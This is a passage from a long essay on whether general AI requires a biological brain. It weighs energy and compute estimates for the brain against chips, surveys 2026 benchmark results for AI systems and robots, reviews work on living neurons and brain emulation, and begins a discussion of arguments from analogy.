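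By 2026 the bounds have proved loose. Companies passed the lifetime anchor years ago without producing the kind of AI Cotra was forecasting, and the evolution anchor is still about 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. Her assumption about software has proved the least accurate. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, the first rate cuts the requirement by a factor of about 16 and the second by more than 30,000. Cotra had already moved her median forecast earlier, to 2040, in 2022. Yudkowsky was right that software would matter, and the error he criticized made the forecast too late.

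### The least energy a thought could use

A physical limit would be more dependable than any of these extrapolations, and there is one for erasing information. Imagine a single gas molecule bouncing around in a box at temperature T. The half of the box it occupies stores one bit, with left for 0 and right for 1. To erase the bit, someone has to leave the molecule on the left whichever side it started on. They could take out the partition and push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle. The molecule pushes back with an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the space it has and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. As the piston squeezes the space from V₀ to V₀/2, the work it does adds up to

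W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

with the integral running from V₀/2 to V₀. All of that energy leaves the box as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that no other way of erasing a bit can use less on average. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Twenty watts is 20 joules a second, so it would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

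This is the basis of Carlsmith's third method. If a machine needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's work. He finds the bound persuasive but not conclusive. The limit doesn't apply to a computation that erases nothing, and a physical process can use little energy but take a lot of computation to calculate, like Cao's interacting proteins.

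If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP, about seven million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. That seems to leave engineers a great deal of room to build something more energy-efficient.

### Cannell's case that the brain is nearly as good as it gets

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that there is much less room to improve on the brain's energy efficiency than there appears to be. He estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best efficiency a device of its size could achieve.

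Cannell argues that random heat makes a bit that uses only the Landauer minimum no more reliable than a coin toss. Even at the voltage the brain uses, about 0.07 volts, a single electron ends up in the wrong place about 6% of the time, so a synapse needs many charged particles to average out the errors. Cannell treats each synaptic event as one multiplication with 8-bit precision, or 256 distinguishable levels. He calculates that this takes about 100,000 particles at roughly 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules each. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ such events a second, the minimum is around a watt or a bit less.

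Cannell then adds the energy needed to send signals along the brain's wiring. The brain contains roughly a million kilometres of wiring, carrying perhaps 10 bits a second. He assumes a minimum amount of energy for every nanometre that a bit travels, which gives about another watt. He estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts, so by his figures it could not use much less.

The energy estimate for synapses depends heavily on the precision assumed. In Cannell's formula, the energy roughly quadruples with each extra bit. He also cites measurements that put the average synapse at about 5 bits, which would make the minimum energy about 64 times lower and leave most of his case dependent on the wiring.

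Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* disputed its estimate of the energy needed to send signals along wires. One noted that an ordinary Ethernet cable carries 10 billion bits a second each way over 100 metres, with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell had predicted about 100 for reliable signals, or 10 with elaborate error correction. Answering a similar objection, Cannell showed that his figure matches the capacitance of ordinary small wires, the amount of charge they hold at a given voltage. The figure may well be right for wires thin enough to pack into a skull or a chip, but it is an engineering estimate rather than a law like Landauer's.

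Another reader thought that Cannell took the brain's method for granted. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, so evolution could never have used a method that needs thousands of steps in a row to recognise a face, but a chip could. For example, a programmer who has only two steps to calculate the sine of an angle needs an enormous table of stored answers. With 200 steps, she can work it out from a formula and store almost nothing. Perhaps some ways of thinking take far less work than the brain's but need too many steps in a row for anything as slow as a brain. Cannell replied that a system able to do everything a brain does has little chance of using much less energy, at least on conventional computers. His calculation of how much energy the brain needs can't establish this, because it covers only the operations a brain uses.

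Cannell also argues that if the brain is close to the limit, AGI will have to become brain-like, because that is what efficient intelligence looks like. He is referring specifically to the way a synapse stores a number and computes with it in the same place. A graphics chip, or GPU, the type most AI runs on, keeps its numbers in separate memory a few centimetres away. Cannell estimates that fetching every connection strength in a brain-sized network once would take about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain leaves those strengths where they are and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances.

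Engineers may well copy the brain by putting memory and arithmetic together on a chip. But as one commenter remarked, if such a chip ran existing AI software, the people writing the software would barely notice. The software would not need to resemble a brain just because the hardware did in this one respect.

### A chip, a data centre and 20 watts

Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and draws up to 1,000 watts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (Epoch AI, September 2026) ranks Colossus 2 first among complete data centres, at about 946 megawatts. If networking, cooling and everything else double the power needed per chip, a site that size could run about 470,000 B200s.

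| | Power | FLOP/s | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, at Carlsmith's central figure | 20 W | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| One B200 chip | 1,000 W | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Data centre of 946 MW | 946,000,000 W | about 10²¹ | about 10¹² |

On these figures the chip is 25 times less efficient than the brain and the data centre about 50 times less. In practice the gap is wider, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. But nearly all the uncertainty is in the first row. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the chip is already four times as efficient, and if it takes 10¹⁷, the chip is 2,500 times less efficient. People who say the brain is vastly more efficient than a computer are usually comparing only how much power each uses, not how much work each does with it.

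The data centre's total is also about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought a machine was unlikely to need more than that. At peak speed, the data centre could do all the arithmetic of a 32-year-old's life so far in less than 20 minutes.

The machine also needs enough memory to store its knowledge. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each holds 5 bits, that is about 60 terabytes, or roughly 330 times the memory of a B200. One chip could therefore do the arithmetic for two brains but couldn't store even one. A cluster of 330 chips could store one, and could do enough arithmetic to run several hundred copies of the same mind at once. The copies could share each read from memory, which would bring power use down to about a kilowatt per copy. Cannell reached a similar figure with the GPUs of 2021. A kilowatt is about 50 times what a brain uses, and around ten times what a whole human body uses.

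At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $900 a year per copy. Running a single copy on the 330 chips would cost about $580,000 a year. If Carlsmith's central figure is too low and a mind needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would occupy all of Colossus 2 and the bill would be over $800 million a year. That is far more than an accountant's salary, but the machine could still do an accountant's work. A machine's power use affects how many copies people can afford and whether it fits inside a robot. It doesn't limit what the machine can do unless the machine needs more power than anyone will pay for or the grid can deliver.

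A commenter made this point to Cannell more bluntly, asking who would care if a machine used ten thousand times as much energy as the mathematician John von Neumann, provided it was smarter and thought faster. Cannell largely agreed that a hundredfold or thousandfold gap would not stop anyone, but he thinks a billionfold gap would. No estimate in Carlsmith's main range comes close to that.

### Thagard's argument from energy

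The philosopher Paul Thagard uses the same facts to argue against functionalism, which he prefers to call substrate independence. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), he argues that real information processing depends on energy and energy depends on material substrates, so information processing depends on material substrates too, and substrate independence is false. Kelly complained that universality ignores limits on time and memory, and Thagard adds energy, since every real thinker needs it.

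Thagard concedes that the argument isn't strictly deductive, since "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. A bigger problem is that the conclusion could mean either that thinking needs some material that can supply and use energy, which is true and which functionalists never denied, or that it needs a particular material, which is the claim Thagard needs. A kettle also depends on energy, but water boils at the same temperature whether gas or electricity heats it, even though the two require quite different equipment.

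Thagard's evidence supports the narrower claim that a material can be capable of thought in principle but need too much energy in practice, because energy is scarce and organisms must get it from food. Nobody will ever run a mind on water pipes and valves, for example. Thagard claims only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases, and water pipes would be one. Silicon would be another only if it needed more energy than we could supply, and the calculations above suggest that it doesn't.

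One of his own examples counts against his argument. He cites neuromorphic chips, which imitate some of the brain's organisation, such as sending a signal only when there is something to report. IBM's TrueNorth performs 46 billion synaptic operations a second on 70 milliwatts, or about 650 billion per joule. It is made of silicon, like the high-power chips he contrasts it with, so any energy it saves comes from its organisation. The example therefore supports the claim that brains are well organised, but it isn't evidence that living matter has an advantage.

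### Dettmers's wall

Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that computers have little room left to improve.

Dettmers starts from the idea that a machine has to bring distant information together and then transform it to compute anything useful. Smaller transistors make transforming data very easy, but moving it becomes relatively harder, and he says the resources required grow with the square of the distance. This is why a chip's larger memory caches are slower than its smaller ones, even though they use the same technology. Designers could easily put far more arithmetic units on a chip, but memory couldn't supply data fast enough to keep up. He adds that transformers are already close to the best physically possible way of moving and transforming data together.

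Dettmers next argues that, as a general rule, steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. For a long time, AI companies hardly noticed because GPUs also improved exponentially, which offset the growing need. He thinks this ended around 2018, when GPUs reached their best performance for the money, and that manufacturers have since relied on one-off tricks such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit and then to 4-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed each time, but there is little room to reduce precision further. He expects improvements in connecting chips into racks to run out in 2026 or 2027, after which each step forward will cost several times as much as the last. He thinks scaling can continue for only one or two more years.

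In the last step of his argument, Dettmers insists that the definition of AGI should include physical work, the largest part of the economy. Robots need real-world training data, which is expensive to collect, and he thinks most of the jobs they can't yet do, such as folding laundry, aren't worth automating.

Dettmers states his claim about GPUs too strongly. Carlsmith priced a V100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2018, at about $10,000 for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that the generation including the B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, a B200 does roughly five times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as the V100 did. Dettmers could fairly answer that a fivefold improvement over most of a decade is slow, and that arithmetic was never the bottleneck.

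Even if Dettmers is right about every limit, his conclusion doesn't follow without an estimate of how far away AGI is. Exponentially growing resource needs may be manageable if two steps are left but not if there are 20. Dettmers also says that biology has reached its own limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't eat enough to feed two larger brains. If so, a physical system at its energy limit can have human-level intelligence. He would need to show that the limit for chips lies below the brain's, and he offers no figure for that. His argument about robots is mostly that people won't bother with them, which doesn't apply to definitions of AGI that leave out physical work.

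Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's team for low-level GPU software, answered within a week. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that the constraints are real but says that today's systems are far from reaching them. Large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and systems answering users' questions often use less than 10%. He also argues that models lag behind hardware. The models people were judging in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had yet to make a difference.

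Fu's first point is weaker than it seems. Going from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, but nobody reaches 100%, and a company can make the gain only once, like the other one-off tricks Dettmers describes. The lag matters more, because it means that models would keep improving for a while even if GPUs stopped improving. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu and Dettmers still disagreed about how much more performance could be gained.

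The evidence since then favours Fu so far. Nvidia began shipping its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, in August 2026, and each has nearly three times the memory bandwidth of a B200, according to its specifications. Dettmers had listed better memory among the few improvements still to come, so this doesn't contradict him, but it eases the bottleneck he cares about most. He had also suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau in AI progress. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, gave OpenAI's new model 167 points on an index that combines many tests, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is about the same pace as in the year before Dettmers wrote. His deadline of 2027 hasn't arrived, however, and companies are spending heavily. SemiAnalysis, which tracks the chip industry, forecast in October 2026 that they would add 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027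 alone. If costs are rising as Dettmers says, one would expect spending like this before progress reaches the limit he predicts.

Dettmers accepts that AI is useful. In January 2026 he wrote that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, should produce more than 90% of people's code and text, and he said that a model had written over 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation. His own research also shows how much a model's results can improve without more hardware. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small model that solved almost none of the real software bugs in a standard test. Dettmers noticed that it kept misspelling the names of functions it tried to look up. Matching each misspelt name to the nearest real one raised its score to 7%, and supplying the closing tags it left out raised it to 14%. Further fixes of this sort brought it to 24%,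 about level with a much larger commercial model at the time, without any more training or a faster chip.

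## What silicon machines and living hardware have achieved

Jaeger expects algorithms to fail where a task is unclear, and Cao doubts that anything unlike a brain could do everything a mind does in everyday life. Researchers can now test both views against existing machines. Other engineers have started from biology, building computers from living neurons or simulations from maps of real brains.

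### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the player in a simple turn-based game without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The test also counts the player's actions, so trying everything at random is a poor strategy. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of the games.

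When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 99.9% for the same model in a different setup.

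The two setups use different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other one, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on results the foundation released in December, gives similar gaps for later models:

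| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But people remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter is arguably the fairer test of what a system can do. The difference between the two scores comes from ordinary software. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level under the official harness.

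These results challenge Roli and colleagues' view that a robot facing an unfamiliar problem could reach a solution of several steps only by luck. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines, even machines that could finish the games. Astra also made up its own shorthand for the rules it had discovered and the moves it planned.

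Roli and colleagues could answer that the possibilities in these games are set in advance, since the games have fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize also says the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. This is a reasonable limit on the result, but the result still counts against the idea that only something alive can pick out what matters in a situation it has never seen.

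### Research mathematics and long tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, with definite answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI claimed 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) gave almost the same figure on Epoch's corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so small differences between scores on the original set meant little, but the rise from 5% to 98% is too big for those errors to explain.

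Problems with known answers are easier than research in one respect, because someone has already shown that they can be solved. Machines have also contributed to open problems. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He adds that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians mainly need to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. If the proof holds up, a silicon machine has helped to settle one of the most famous questions in mathematics. Penrose could still argue that no program matches human insight in principle, but he would have more difficulty finding an achievement that shows it.

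METR, which evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

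METR treats time-horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are hard enough to show where a model fails half the time. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear instructions and a way to score the result, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any two-day job in an office.

### Research that nobody can score automatically

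In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed those supports. They took the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data differs from what a model was trained on. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on graphics chips to write its own paper on each question. Researchers from the original teams then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

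The engineering went better than the researchers' colleagues had predicted. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost every fault they met, needing help only with a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

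This fits Jaeger's prediction better than the game results do. The question was open, nobody had defined success precisely, and the agents were bad at judging what was worth pursuing.

The details make it less clear that the agents lacked something only an organism has. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them alongside many minor ones. The agents gave all of these faults similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. So the machines could detect the serious faults but didn't act on them properly, and better training might correct that. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the training signal, though they can't tell whether theirs was reliable, because it never saw a good paper.

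Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were grading. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar faults. Both models are older than Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones.

### Hands

The gap is easier to see in housework. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested nine of them on controlling a simulated humanoid robot. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each had five practice runs at every task before facing unfamiliar rooms. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed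 a total of five dishes in the rack. When they managed to put a box on a shelf, they had the robot squeeze it between its palms.

Robots do better at narrow jobs in places arranged for them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a 96% success rate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 at sorting parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. The figure covers only one task, and the article doesn't describe an independent test.

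The robot's poor grasping has more ordinary possible causes than the lack of a living body, though someone who thinks intelligence needs one might expect this pattern of machines strong at mathematics and weak at laundry. The simulated robot had three-fingered hands and a camera on its head, whereas the skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors. Delays also affect performance. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five attempts out of ten, taking a median of 16.6 minutes. The experimenters then gave it controls for adjusting its speed and sending several commands at once. The same model succeeded in all ten attempts, in a median of four minutes, though neither it nor the arms had become any more like an organism.

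### How much a learner has to be shown

Machines also need far more examples than people do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023). Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than 100,000 times as much language.

Part of this gap comes from how companies choose to train models. The BabyLM Challenge asked researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, and the winning entry scored higher overall on the challenge's tests of grammar and understanding than a model trained on trillions. It still could not match a 13-year-old, because the tests covered only a small part of what a 13-year-old can do with language.

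Children also see and handle what people are talking about. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera that one baby wore on his head. In tests that required matching a word to one of four pictures, the network was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a standard network can learn some words from a small part of one child's experience.

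Adults also learn very quickly when solving puzzles, and machines have been catching up with them. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, shows a few examples of a rule applied to coloured grids and asks for the result in a new case. The best score in its annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) says that the winning system used openly available AI and had no internet access. But the comparison with people depends on what preparation is counted. A system that needs only three examples of a rule may have needed billions of words of training beforehand, while a person has learned from less but has a brain shaped by evolution.

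This is the best reason so far to suspect that brains learn in a way engineers haven't matched. It doesn't show whether the difference comes from living cells or from a learning method that would run equally well on a chip.

### The dispute over AGI

OpenAI says that Astra has reached the ceiling of both FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol used the standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made this comparison. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress but doesn't claim that it is AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

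OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, so it is unclear whether Astra meets this definition.

The standard for AGI also tends to change. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people once regarded chess as a summit of human intellect, then decided it wasn't enough once machines had mastered it. But refusing to call Astra an AGI doesn't always mean changing the standard. Deciding which experiment to run next, which machines have done badly, was part of human intellectual work long before they tried it. If the definition leaves out physical work, the laundry no longer counts against Astra, but the two rejected papers still do.

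### Neurons on a chip

The most direct way to use biology is to grow neurons and connect them to a computer. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes. The system, called DishBrain, played a version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity in certain areas moved the paddle. The cells received a regular, predictable pulse when the paddle hit the ball and irregular pulses when it missed. The researchers expected the cells to change their activity to avoid the unpredictable input.

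The rallies became longer within five minutes of play, while cultures that received no feedback didn't improve. The peer-reviewed paper is good evidence that neurons in a dish can adapt to a task. But the rallies were still short, and Balci and colleagues (2023) objected in the same journal that the results didn't justify talk of intelligence or sentience.

Later work from the same group suggests that cultures may learn from little experience. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) gave the cultures and three standard learning algorithms the same small number of Pong games, and the cultures improved more. With enough games, however, such algorithms play Pong better than people do.

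Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, began selling a boxed version called the CL1 in 2025 and says it can keep the neurons alive for up to six months. In 2026 it also demonstrated neurons on a CL1 playing the shooting game Doom, though rather badly. A conventional learning program helped connect the cells to the game, so it is hard to say how much of the learning the cells did.

Organoids are small three-dimensional clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence*, Cai, Ao and colleagues (2023) turned recordings of eight people saying vowels into patterns of electrical pulses, sent them into an organoid, and trained a simple program to identify the speaker from its responses. In this method, called reservoir computing, the tissue transforms the signal in complicated ways, and only the program that reads it out has to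 learn from labelled examples. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% over two days, though an ordinary laptop can learn to tell eight voices apart much more accurately. A drug that blocked changes in the synapses prevented the improvement, which suggests that the tissue had adapted too.

Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026), in *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, want to combine living neurons with AI, but they explain why progress is slow. Neuron cultures differ from one another and change over time. Engineers also can't adjust each connection directly to reduce an error, the way they do when they train an artificial network. The paper warns that any claim of saving energy has to count the energy used to keep the cells alive, record from them and stimulate them.

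### Copying the organisation in silicon

Neuromorphic chips, the type Thagard cited, are modelled on the brain's organisation but contain no brain cells. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a computer built from these chips. Intel says it has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, which is more neurons than many animals have, but this number doesn't measure the computer's ability.

The best peer-reviewed results are about efficiency. Modha, Akopyan and colleagues (2023), in *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, found that IBM's NorthPole chip classified about 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with similar manufacturing technology. Like a brain, NorthPole keeps memory and arithmetic together, but it doesn't use pulses. It ran an ordinary image-recognition network, so it did a familiar job with less energy, without showing any new ability.

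Emulation copies a particular animal's brain. In 2024 researchers published the wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated most of it using simple textbook models of neurons (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024). In the simulation, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which other neurons would set off feeding, and experiments on live flies largely confirmed these predictions.

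The simulated neurons all had the same basic properties, and the model left out learning and most of the chemistry on Cao's list. This reflex, at least, depended mostly on how the neurons were connected.

A wiring map doesn't give the strength of every connection, which was also the obstacle with the roundworm. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the mapped wiring and trained the unknown values until it could detect motion. Its simulated neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies.

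In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly body walking, grooming and feeding under the control of a brain model based on Shiu's. Eon chose which of the model's outputs controlled which movements, and separate programs, trained on recordings of real flies, moved the legs. The engineering was impressive, and the video persuaded some viewers that someone had uploaded a fly, but no peer-reviewed emulation yet reproduces everything a fly does.

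### Comparing the two routes

A single silicon machine that solves unfamiliar games refutes the claim that only living matter can solve them. Failure is much harder to interpret. A robot may drop a plate because of poor fingers, slow software, too little practice or some deeper defect, and only the deeper defect could be a lack of biology. Anyone who concludes that the robot failed because it isn't alive has to rule out the other causes, and the robot arms with better controls show how easily one of those can be responsible.

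The results from living hardware call for the same caution. It hasn't come close to conventional AI at anything that requires general intelligence, but it has received far less funding and might have done better with more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Cortical Labs raised about $10 million in its main funding round of 2023.

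A better test of the biological view would be to put living tissue into a machine and see whether the machine gained an ability that an artificial component couldn't supply. According to Barros and colleagues, the hypothesis that such a combination could do things neither part can do alone still needs testing.

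## What an argument from analogy must show, tested on flight

Existing machines could lack general intelligence for many reasons, so their failures don't show whether it needs biology. People on both sides therefore look for a precedent, most often flight. Engineers built aircraft without feathers, flapping or muscle, so perhaps they can also build AGI without living neurons. But someone could argue the opposite by pointing out that no airliner can land on a twig. To judge between these arguments, we need to know when an analogy counts as evidence.

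### When a comparison supports a conclusion

An argument from analogy starts with a familiar case, called the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, called the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form. The two cases are alike in some known ways and the source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way that other planets might well have inhabitants, because like the Earth they go round the sun and turn on an axis, and some have moons. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made mice bend their tails into an S, an effect researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound would also relieve pain, and it did. Both arguments have the same form, so something else must make Schaumann's better.

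The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy in two columns, one for the source and one for the target, and sorted their features using names that John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The positive analogy is what the source and target share, and the negative analogy is what they are known not to share. The neutral analogy is whatever the source has and the target may or may not have, and the argument's conclusion always comes from it. If the source is the Earth and the target is Mars, having a moon belongs to the positive analogy, having thick air to the negative and having life to the neutral.

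Counting the features in each group does little to show whether an analogy holds. Benjamin Franklin listed 12 ways lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, and correctly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. Physicists of the same period had good reasons to compare heat to a fluid, since it flows from hotter places to colder ones. Many concluded that the total amount of heat never changes, which is false because an engine turns heat into work.

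The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a match between relations, whether or not the things are alike. Wires don't look much like water pipes, but a voltage difference drives current through a wire much as a pressure difference drives water through a pipe. People find such matches hard to spot. In one experiment Gentner describes, people had to argue a point by comparing a situation with a film they had seen. 70% of them used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. A comparison may therefore come to mind easily just because two things look alike, which is no reason to trust it.

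Matching relations can mislead too. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", among lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that lines of the same length do.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, therefore requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the one we want to infer, and no known difference in the target that would break this connection. By this standard, a closer match can make an argument weaker. Take the argument that microbes may live on Mars because they live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it a worse match for Antarctica but a better place for life, because the microbes survive despite the cold.

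In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton doubts that any general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each good analogy relies on a fact that covers both cases. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon through his telescope. They grew and joined the bright part as it advanced. Mountain tops on Earth also catch the sun before the valleys do, so he concluded that the moon had mountains, and he estimated that the highest was about four miles high. His inference depends on sunlight travelling in straight lines and casting shadows in both places. The Earth was only a convenient example, and Norton remarks that a face turning towards a lantern would have worked as well. The moon also has low areas that resemble seas, but they contain no water. That analogy fails because the relevant fact about the Earth doesn't hold on the moon.

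The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this advice is least useful when nobody knows whether one fact covers both cases. Comparisons between AGI and other technologies are mostly of that kind. Even so, these ideas suggest four questions to ask about any analogy:

1. Which relations do the two cases share, apart from looking alike?
2. In the familiar case, what connects those relations to the conclusion?
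3. Does any known difference break that connection in the new case?
4. What do we know about the new case, apart from the comparison, that suggests the connection holds there?

For flight, Hesse's columns might begin like this:

| | Building aeroplanes | Building AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Evolution solved the problem first | Evolution solved the problem first |
| Positive analogy | Engineers began before anyone fully understood birds | Engineers began before anyone fully understood brains |
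| Negative analogy | Flight evolved at least four times | Human-level intelligence evolved once, as far as we know |
| Negative analogy | One equation gives the lift of any wing | No equation gives the intelligence of any system |
| Neutral analogy | A design much simpler than the animal was enough | Nobody knows yet |

### Why a complicated brain is weak evidence

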